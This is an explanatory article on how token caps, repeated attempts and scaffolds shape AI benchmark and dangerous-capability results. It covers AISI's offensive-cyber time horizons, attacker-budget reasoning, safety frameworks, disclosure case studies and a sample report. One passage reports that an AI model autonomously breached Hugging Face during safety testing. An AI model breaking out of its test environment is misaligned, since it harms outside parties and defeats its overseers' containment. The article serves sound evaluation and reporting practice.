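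The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for dangerous capability. The sample was large enough to show that success rises with the budget, but too small to measure the success rates precisely. AISI also could not fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's.

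Attackers can also use compute to improve an agent before they run it. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a paper from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that less than $36 of compute improved an agent's performance on a public hacking benchmark by over 40% relative to the baseline. Some of the methods changed the agent itself, so a test that only lets the original agent run for longer may understate what an attacker could achieve with the same money.

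### How the cap changes a time horizon

AISI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. To estimate it, AISI measures how often the model succeeds at each task and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

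Larger budgets lengthen the horizon considerably. The first two rows below come from AISI, and the third comes from Lyptus Research, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Model | Chance of success | Horizon at the smaller budget | Horizon at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in 2026 | 80% | about 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | about 14 hours (50 million) |
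| One recent frontier model | 80% | about 40 minutes (2.5 million) | about 4 hours (50 million) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 3.1 hours (2 million) | 10.5 hours (10 million) |

The three results are fairly consistent, although the tests and success rates differ. In each case, doubling the number of tokens multiplied the horizon by about 1.5 to 1.7 on average.

The 14-hour figure is very uncertain. When AISI described its suite earlier in 2026, the longest task took a person 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI also said at the time that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate their horizons. The later estimates use a penalised fit, which can give a finite answer even when a model solves nearly everything, but that answer then depends partly on the penalty.

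The cap also changes how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Its earlier estimate, at the lower cap, was that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. A trend 60% steeper than that would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold a year. (This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the comparison between caps.)

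### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer generally take agents more tokens. AISI looked at the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. It found a relation of the form

tokens = c × h^α

where h is the human time, c is a constant and α is between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. An eight-hour task therefore takes between 4.3 and 8 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

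Suppose a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million covers that task, but an eight-hour task needs 4.3 to 8 million, so the agent would fail it however capable it is. A cap of 50 million covers both. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with under 30 million tokens.

The relation is too loose for a tester to calculate the right budget from human time alone. AISI's data include only tasks that some agent solved, and leaving out tasks that needed more tokens than the cap probably makes α too low. AISI also found large exceptions: Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest cyber tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens.

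Raising the token cap 20-fold lengthened the frontier horizon about sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the horizon would have grown at least 20-fold, so many longer tasks must also be harder in ways that more tokens do not overcome.

### Budgets based on what an attacker could spend

Several companies have a preparedness framework or similar policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. In the abstract of his conference talk, Brown, the OpenAI researcher who advocates score-versus-compute curves, proposes updating these frameworks for "realistic high-compute use". He suggests testing at several compute budgets, projecting the results to higher budgets with a stated uncertainty, and naming a budget in each capability threshold.

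If a threshold doesn't specify a budget, the same model can be both above and below it. If the threshold is a 20% success rate, AISI's hypothetical model is below it with 2 million tokens and above it with 50 million. Defining the threshold as "a 20% success rate with up to 50 million tokens per attempt" makes it clear that the second result counts.

Brown's example is Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that gives Google's model more inference compute for hard problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports 84.6% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. A safety test of the ordinary mode would not show what the model could do in Deep Think mode. Testing Deep Think once would not find the limit of the model's abilities either, since a user can run it many times and combine the results.

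Brown also considers someone spending $10 million on one task. AISI spent less than $60 on its most expensive run with a 50-million-token limit, so Brown's figure is more than 160,000 times as much.

Cerruti's May 2026 Hugging Face post, *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, makes the argument in economic terms. An attacker has reason to spend more when the potential payoff is larger, so the tester's budget is a poor guide to what an attacker will spend. Cerruti recommends assessing the risk at several levels of attacker effort and stating the conditions under which each safety claim holds.

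A simple model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose success is worth V dollars to an attacker, and each tenfold increase in spending raises the chance of success by b. After x dollars, one more dollar raises the chance by b/(x ln 10). It is worth spending as long as the expected gain is more than a dollar, which is true until

x = bV / ln 10

If b is 5 percentage points and V is $1 million, the attacker should spend about $21,700. A test that stops at $60 covers very little of the range up to that amount. The calculation leaves out the attacker's other costs and the risk of getting caught, and it does not apply to attackers who want to cause harm rather than make money.

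Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is similar to cost-of-pass. Testers can also use it to choose a budget. If the budget is very small, few attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. If it is very large, the agent wastes money on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. These invented results show the risk of stopping at that budget.

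| Limit per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $99 | $50 |
| $10 | 30 | $850 | $28 |
| $100 | 40 | $6,650 | $166 |

The cost per success is lowest with a $10 limit, but a tester who stops there misses ten successes. Each of those costs an extra $580, which is worth paying for an attacker who gains $10,000 from a success. The lowest cost per success shows when an attack becomes cheap, but a safety test also has to find out what attackers can do by spending more.

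### Projecting to budgets that nobody has tested

Projection works best for repeated independent attempts at a task, because the pass@k formula applies to any number of attempts. The best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues also stayed accurate well beyond the data they used to choose it, though it describes the quality of answers rather than dangerous capabilities.

For a single agent that works for longer, there is no comparable formula, and forecasting its results remains an open question.

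A tester can check a projection by leaving out the score at the largest tested budget, fitting a curve to the remaining scores and predicting the missing one. In a small check of this kind with the AlphaCode results, a straight line fitted to the clustered scores for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 programs predicts 37.1% for a million. The actual score was 34.2%, so the projection was about 3 points too high after only one tenfold increase.

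The choice of curve can matter much more over a wider range. AISI's hypothetical model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Extended through those points to 1 billion tokens, a straight line on a logarithmic axis predicts 53%, and an S-shaped logistic curve predicts 75%. If the model has already reached a plateau, the score stays at 30%. A margin of error based on only one of these curves would be too narrow. A budget of $10 million for one task would require a much longer projection, to more than 100,000 times the cost of AISI's most expensive run.

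Evaluators learn even less from a score of zero at every tested budget, unless the test also counts partial progress, as The Last Ones does. The budgets needed can be very large. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not.

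Projecting results from shorter runs may not work at all for tasks that take a model a year. An agent can fail late in a long project because it has lost track of earlier decisions or built on a mistake it made months before, and short runs give little evidence about such failures. Even the first month may be unrepresentative if the agent plans for the whole year.

The tester could not check such a projection in time for the result to be useful. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At that pace, several newer models would come out before a year-long test ended. With more money, the tester could run more attempts in parallel, but could do little to shorten a run in which each step depends on the one before.

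### Reasons to use smaller budgets

High-budget tests take time and money, and both are scarce. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that compute costs were rising sharply while some testers had far less time with models before release. A test that takes weeks is of little use to someone who has to decide within days.

The cost of a safety test depends on how much compute the tester allows for each attempt. With a limit of 50 million tokens, runs in the AISI study cost about $10 on average. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. At $10,000 per attempt, the same test would cost $3.55 million per model. A tester could reserve the largest budgets for the hardest tasks and for models whose scores are still rising.

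Long tests can also be dangerous because they keep a potentially harmful agent running. Axios reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. A larger budget gives an agent more opportunities to do something like this, so the tester needs to contain it reliably for longer.

A low token cap can be useful for tracking progress. AISI kept its limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it could calculate horizons and compare them over time, but acknowledged that this understated what the models could do. A tester can use a low cap to track the trend and a higher one to decide whether a model is safe to release.

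McFadyen and colleagues recommend looking at both ends of the curve. The high end shows what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the low end shows how accessible a capability is, since far more people can afford a task that costs $5 than one that costs $10,000.

That distinction may not last long. If the cost of a $10,000 task fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for fixed benchmark scores, the task would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. If it fell fivefold a year, the slow end of the range Gundlach and colleagues found, the task would cost $2,000 and then $400. Neither rate comes from tests of dangerous capabilities, so the actual fall could be faster or slower.

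### What safety frameworks and laws require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets no inference budget for safety tests. A model meets one of its capability thresholds if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons refers to a well-resourced team, and a footnote gives the example of a programme with "millions of dollars available". The policy does not specify how much of that money the team might spend on inference.

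Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for using 1% of compute for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, because specific methods could become outdated. In a review that same month, included in its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n, but it considered the risk of having substantially underestimated its models to be low.

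OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound. This is the right way to read a test with a capped budget, but it doesn't show how far the model's real ability might exceed the bound.

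European law uses training compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Giving the finished model a larger inference budget does not change that number, even if it makes the model much more capable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's separate policy for its duties under the Act depends on legal compute thresholds, while the *Preparedness Framework* does not.

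Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The 2025 version lists test-time compute among the things evaluators should adjust to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities. Under the code, developers should also match relevant misuse actors' ability to elicit those capabilities and give evaluators enough compute for long and repeated runs. The code does not set a minimum in tokens or dollars, so developers still have to justify the amount.

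AISI, an official tester, calls for evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. It now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large budgets for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

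## Checking a published score and writing a complete one

Most published scores appear as a bar on a chart or a number in a table, with the test conditions in a footnote or omitted. Eight questions cover the conditions that most often change what a score means.

| Question | The risk if nobody answers it |
|---|---|
| How many attempts did the model make at each task? | A score from 64 attempts passes for a score from one |
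| How did the tester turn the attempts into a score? | Readers take the best attempt for a typical one |
| Which effort setting did the model use? | Customers on the default setting get worse results than they expected |
| What was the cap on tokens, turns or time? | Running out of budget looks like a lack of ability |
| Which scaffold ran the model? | The model gets credit for what the scaffold did |
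| What feedback did the model get during the test? | A model with oracle feedback can guess until it is right |
| What did the whole run use, in tokens and dollars? | Extra spending looks like a better model |
| Did the rivals have the same conditions? | Two sound scores make an unsound comparison |

A score with missing answers may still be accurate, but a reader has less to compare it with.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

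When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it let ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, publish many of these details. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the samples, tokens and scores at two levels of compute. On 100 semi-private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute went into more samples rather than longer reasoning. The gain of 11.8 points took 170 times as many tokens, or about 5.3 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

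The rule for turning 1,024 samples into an answer is missing. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 searched for solutions.

Dollar costs were harder to determine than token counts because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the first published figure, $6,677 for the six-sample run on 400 public puzzles, which implies $60 per million tokens. At the time, ARC Prize gave no cost for the larger configuration but noted that it used about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize has since changed the assumed price twice. The table applies each price to the token counts for the 100 semi-private puzzles.

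| Price used | Per million tokens | Whole run, 6 samples | Per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $2,010 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 (o1-pro's price) | $600 | $20,100 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 (o3-pro's price) | $80 | $2,680 | $4,560 |

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports the March revision of the estimated cost per task, from around $3,000 to possibly $30,000. A reader who saw only that story would now have a figure more than six times too high. The model did the same work in every row. At the March price, even the six-sample run would have exceeded the $10,000 limit under which it had just taken first place on ARC Prize's public leaderboard. One row of the foundation's table still seems to use that price. It lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens, which would cost $8,880 at the December 2025 rate.

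The 87.5% score was real, but it came from a version of o3 that customers could not buy. OpenAI had trained that version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The o3 it released in April 2025 scored 41% at low compute and 53% at medium on the same benchmark, according to The Decoder.

### Votes beside single attempts

In February 2025, xAI launched its Grok 3 models with a chart of scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The bars for xAI's models had a lighter upper part, which showed how much a majority vote over 64 attempts raised the score. With the vote, Grok 3 reached 93.3%, or 28 problems. xAI left out the majority-vote score for OpenAI's o3-mini, so that model's bar had no lighter part.

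TechCrunch reported that both Grok 3 reasoning models scored below o3-mini at high effort when each model had one attempt. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though those compared OpenAI's own models. xAI's chart showed the vote, so the extra compute was not strictly hidden, but the lead still came from comparing 64 attempts with one. Readers could compare single attempts using the solid parts of the bars, but could not tell which model would score highest if all of them used voting.

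Anthropic has usually put this information in footnotes. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 84.8% on GPQA used 256 samples. For Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, it reported two scores each on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4 scored 72.5% in ordinary runs and 79.4% in "high compute" runs, and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and 80.2%. According to the footnote, the high-compute system made several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the software's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. It did not use the hidden tests.

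That footnote specifies the selection rule and the feedback, so a user with the same visible tests could in principle copy the method. But it does not give the number of attempts. A seven-point gain would be well worth four attempts, but might be of no practical use if it took 400. The lower scores are the ones comparable to a rival model's single-attempt score.

### Two scores for o3 on FrontierMath

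OpenAI also announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI said the result took aggressive use of test-time compute. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 and got about 10%.

Compute is only one of at least four possible reasons for the difference. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more compute, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems, one with 180 and the other with 290. The model was also a different version. Without runs that change one of these at a time, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed to the 15-point difference. The 10% score was the better guide for someone deciding whether to use the released model, while the 25% score was better evidence of what OpenAI's technology could achieve at the time.

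### One benchmark, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3, the later test of interactive puzzles, shows how much a scaffold can change a score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's score of only 7.8% to two features of the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

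According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that its official scores use one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. A buyer who will use OpenAI's own software wants to know how the model performs there, but a researcher comparing models from several companies needs a common interface, even though one can suit some companies' models better than others.

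Since September 2026, ARC Prize has reported results from both the standard scaffold and a "Provider Adapter", which uses the provider's own tools for managing context. It made this change with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% at best on the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. On the games that Astra solved with both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

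The results table on OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra lists the model's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran on OpenAI's scaffold with two changed settings, but not that the other two scores came from the standard scaffold. On the standard scaffold, Astra led Opus 5 by 32.5 points instead of 69.7. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points above its best standard result.

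The same gap appeared again with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. ARC Prize's figures are 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The table adds results for other models from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and a test of Opus 5 from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Other scaffold | Type of other scaffold |
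|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Provider Adapter |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Provider Adapter |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% | Strands Agents' own |

Fable leads by 11 points on the standard scaffold, although comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% would suggest that OpenAI had the better model. The adapter scores don't settle which model is better either, because four models are within 3 points of the ceiling and hard to tell apart. The result for Opus 5 needs extra care because Strands Agents was testing its own product. Scores can also depend on the task set. On the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize uses for its official scores.

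*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports another high score on the public games, obtained with an unusual selection rule. The team ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, then ran Claude Fable 5 on any game where Opus scored below 80 and kept the higher score. The paper discloses this rule, so a reader can estimate its effect. If every run of a game is equally likely to score 70 or 95, the average score is 82.5, but rerunning after each 70 and keeping the higher score raises the average reported score to about 88.8. Like pass@k, the rule also relies on the official score.

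### Human scores need the same questions

Developers often compare a model's score with a human one, and human testers also get several attempts. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, because each task had two to ten people try it and at least two solve it. This is closer to pass@k for a group than to one person's score. On the first ARC-AGI, two testers scored 97% and 98% individually, and 100% between them.

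ARC Prize describes every ARC-AGI-3 game as solvable by humans, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The score penalises extra moves as well as failures, so 48% does not mean that the average tester solved about half the games. A model that scores 62.7% is well short of perfect play but may still outscore a typical person.

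### What developers disclose now

OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra covers more than 40 benchmarks, and one sentence below the tables applies to all of them: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Scores on different benchmarks can therefore come from different effort settings, and there may be no single setting that achieves them all. Picking the maximum also inflates a score slightly, just like reporting the best of several runs. The tables give no token counts, costs or numbers of runs.

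Some of the footnotes are more informative. On a test of agents' ability to exploit recent flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the table lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the footnote, OpenAI attributes the 5.5% to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for Sol when it hit fewer limits. With the higher figure, Astra's success rate is about three times Sol's instead of seven times. For another security test, OpenAI removed a six-hour limit for both of its own models and said that this made little difference. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, it reported that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

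Anthropic discloses changes to the tests. OpenAI's footnotes refer to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes three modifications to BenchCAD, a design benchmark, and changes to the tasks and grading of OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI used Anthropic's modified results for BenchCAD and official settings for OSWorld 2.0. Anthropic has also published multi-attempt attack rates for its safety tests. Google published its Gemini 3 Deep Think scores under that mode's name, so readers at least know that they did not come from the ordinary mode.

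In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises "better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens" from its newest models. Independent measurements of output tokens per task by Artificial Analysis give this claim some support. OpenAI's models made up most of the frontier of score against tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model on it from another company. Outside testers can supply missing token counts this way for any model on sale, but not for internal versions or special high-compute runs.

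Patel and colleagues disclose much more in their paper on the GIM benchmark. They ran nearly every configuration five times on each problem and published the average token use, about 13,700 tokens per attempt. They also explain how they handled failed requests. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.4 returned cut-off or empty answers 2.3% of the time. With those answers counted as wrong, it scored lower than at the next-highest setting. Patel and colleagues treated them as missing data, which restored the expected order.

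That is reasonable when a server fails, but it would be a mistake when the model has used up its tokens, because not finishing an answer within the token budget is a failure at that budget. A report should count the two kinds of failure separately.

### Reporting standards

ARC Prize has the strictest rules on cost. After the o3 test, it required every reported result to include efficiency, initially measured by total cost and cost per task. Entrants in its competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site, had $50 of compute for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. In mid-2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, marked unfinished tasks as wrong and labelled estimated costs as provisional.

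A hard limit makes entries comparable, but it removes the top of the score-versus-compute curve. All 12 GPT-6 Astra runs that ARC Prize published cost between $17,332 and $49,791, so a strict $10,000 limit would have excluded the best scores on record at the time. A leaderboard can avoid this by showing every run and marking those above the limit.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, has a project called Every Eval Ever that provides a shared format for results so other researchers can find and reuse them. Its software converts logs from common testing tools such as AISI's Inspect, but it cannot recover a budget that the tester never recorded.

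Two other standards cover more than inference budgets. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on choosing and running automated benchmarks for language models, and on analysing and reporting the results. STREAM, a 2025 standard for developers' reports on dangerous capabilities, started with chemical and biological tests and includes a three-page template. Reports that follow it should describe how the tester drew out the model's abilities and how the results affected the developer's decisions.

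These standards suit different readers. ARC Prize's rules make entries to one benchmark comparable on cost, and STREAM helps a reader judge whether a safety test was thorough enough. A developer could follow STREAM closely without publishing a dollar figure, or meet ARC Prize's cost rule without explaining how it chose an answer from many samples. AISI's list of limits to disclose (tokens, turns, cost and time) could be added to any of these standards.

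### What a fuller report costs

The most common objection to all this is the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article that presents EvalEval's project, gives several examples. One run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829 before any discount for cached text. A full evaluation on PaperBench, where agents reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on mostly single runs, and running everything eight times would have cost $320,000.

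The GAIA figure may be too high, because it comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where logging errors doubled many of the published costs. But even half that sum is a lot for a university group that wants to test several models repeatedly.

Most of this expense comes from running tests. Reporting adds very little because the provider returns token counts with each answer, and the tester already knows the cap, the scaffold and the number of attempts. A team that can afford only one run can still report that run in full.

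High spending does not guarantee a good test either. The article cites a $22,000 study by Exgentic, which runs the Open Agent Leaderboard. The study found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. A score without a cost is of little use to a buyer if the cost of the same tasks can vary this much.

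Testers can also choose cheaper designs:

- **Fewer questions.** On benchmarks of short questions, a small sample often preserves the ranking. One study cut the 14,000 questions of MMLU to 100 with an error of about 2%. Agent benchmarks allow much less. Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and such a sample gives a poor estimate of the full benchmark's score and cost.
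- **Fewer runs.** Logged token totals let one set of attempts cover every budget below the cap, and successive halving drops weak agents early.
- **A narrower test.** A version of PaperBench that marks the code without running it costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500, but it no longer tests whether the agent can reproduce the results.
- **Shared results.** A laboratory, a university group and an auditor may all pay for the same run because none of them published the details.

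According to the article, using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shrinking benchmarks combined. That seems too strong, because using a result twice only halves the bill, which is no better than the low end of the savings from selecting tasks for agents. Reuse does have the advantage of losing no information.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Reporting token counts and their cost at list prices discloses little that is secret about a model already on sale, though its developer may object that inference spending is a trade secret. Customers already see how many tokens each answer used and what it cost, and firms such as Artificial Analysis publish averages. These figures do not reveal the model's size, the text of its reasoning or the developer's own costs.

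The objection has more force for an unreleased system, but OpenAI's o3 preview offers a workable compromise. Although OpenAI had not set a price, ARC Prize could still publish the sample and token counts and report that one configuration used 172 times as much compute as the other. That ratio alone would have shown that the last 12 points took far more compute. A developer that will not give even a ratio can mark the score "budget undisclosed" and keep it out of charts that include rivals' scores.

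Another objection is that developers will game any cost figure they have to publish. They could leave out discarded attempts, time a test to fall within a discount, or design a run to finish just under a leaderboard's limit. They could also move spending into tuning, which a cost per task would not include. Price changes can also distort cost figures without any bad intent. GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices are 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, but its price for cached input is 60% lower, so the saving is much larger for an agent that mostly re-reads old text than for a short question.

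Reporting raw token counts by type, the date of the prices and the total number of attempts would expose most of these tricks. If the model is on sale, an outsider can rerun a few tasks and compare the token use with the published counts. A developer that understated its tokens would also have to explain why its customers' bills were higher than those counts implied. None of these checks would catch a developer that lied about an internal system, but that developer could lie about the score too.

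### A sample report

The following report is for an invented model, Heron 2, tested by its developer on an invented benchmark of software repairs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2, version of 3 November 2026, high effort |
| Tasks | All 200 tasks; none was public before the test |
| Success | The repaired program passes every hidden test |
| Attempts | Five independent attempts per task, 1,000 in all, with one submission each |
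| Main score | pass@1: 61.0% (95% interval 55% to 67%, from resampling the tasks) |
| Other scores | pass@5: 74.5%; pass^5: 44.0% |
| Cap | 2 million tokens per attempt, counting all input and output; the prompt states the cap |
| Score at smaller budgets, from the same attempts | 22% at 100,000 tokens, 44% at 500,000, 54% at 1 million |
| Slope at the cap | 23 points per tenfold increase, so the score is still rising |
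| How attempts ended | 610 correct, 210 wrong, 180 out of tokens |
| Scaffold | The developer's public command-line scaffold, version 1.4 |
| Feedback | The software's visible tests; nothing from the hidden tests |
| Tokens | Ordinary input 60 million, cache reads 690 million, cache writes 30 million, output (with reasoning) 20 million |
| Prices per million, 3 November 2026 | $3.00, $0.30, $3.75 and $15.00, in the same order |
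| Cost | $799.50 for the model and $40.00 for computers |
| Average cost | $0.84 per attempt; $1.38 per correct repair |
| Spread of cost | Median attempt $0.55; most expensive tenth over $2.00 each |
| Server errors | Nine attempts restarted; the totals include their tokens |
| Fixed cost | $120 to tune the prompt on 50 separate tasks |
| Comparison | Heron 1 with the same tasks, scaffold, cap and number of attempts: 52.0% at $0.61 per attempt |
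| Records | Token logs and transcripts are public |

Different readers would use different rows. Someone who takes the first answer needs the 61.0%, while someone with a reliable check could reach 74.5% by paying for up to five attempts. A safety tester would ask for a run with a higher token cap, because 180 attempts ran out of tokens and the curve was still steep. A buyer whose provider halves the price of cache reads can work out that the same run would cost $103.50 less.

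The report shows that Heron 2 cost 38% more per attempt than the other model in the comparison row, even though both had the same cap, so some of its 9-point lead may come from extra spending. The developer could check this by plotting both models' scores against average cost.

A chart caption or a social media post has no room for all of this. The minimum version keeps the facts that a reader cannot reconstruct:

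> Heron 2 (3 November 2026 version, high effort) solved 61% of 200 tasks on a single attempt, averaged over five attempts per task (95% interval 55% to 67%). It ran in the developer's public scaffold with a cap of 2 million tokens per attempt and no feedback from the hidden tests. An attempt used 800,000 tokens on average and cost $0.84 at that day's prices. The score was still rising at the cap. Heron 1 scored 52% under the same conditions, at $0.61 per attempt.
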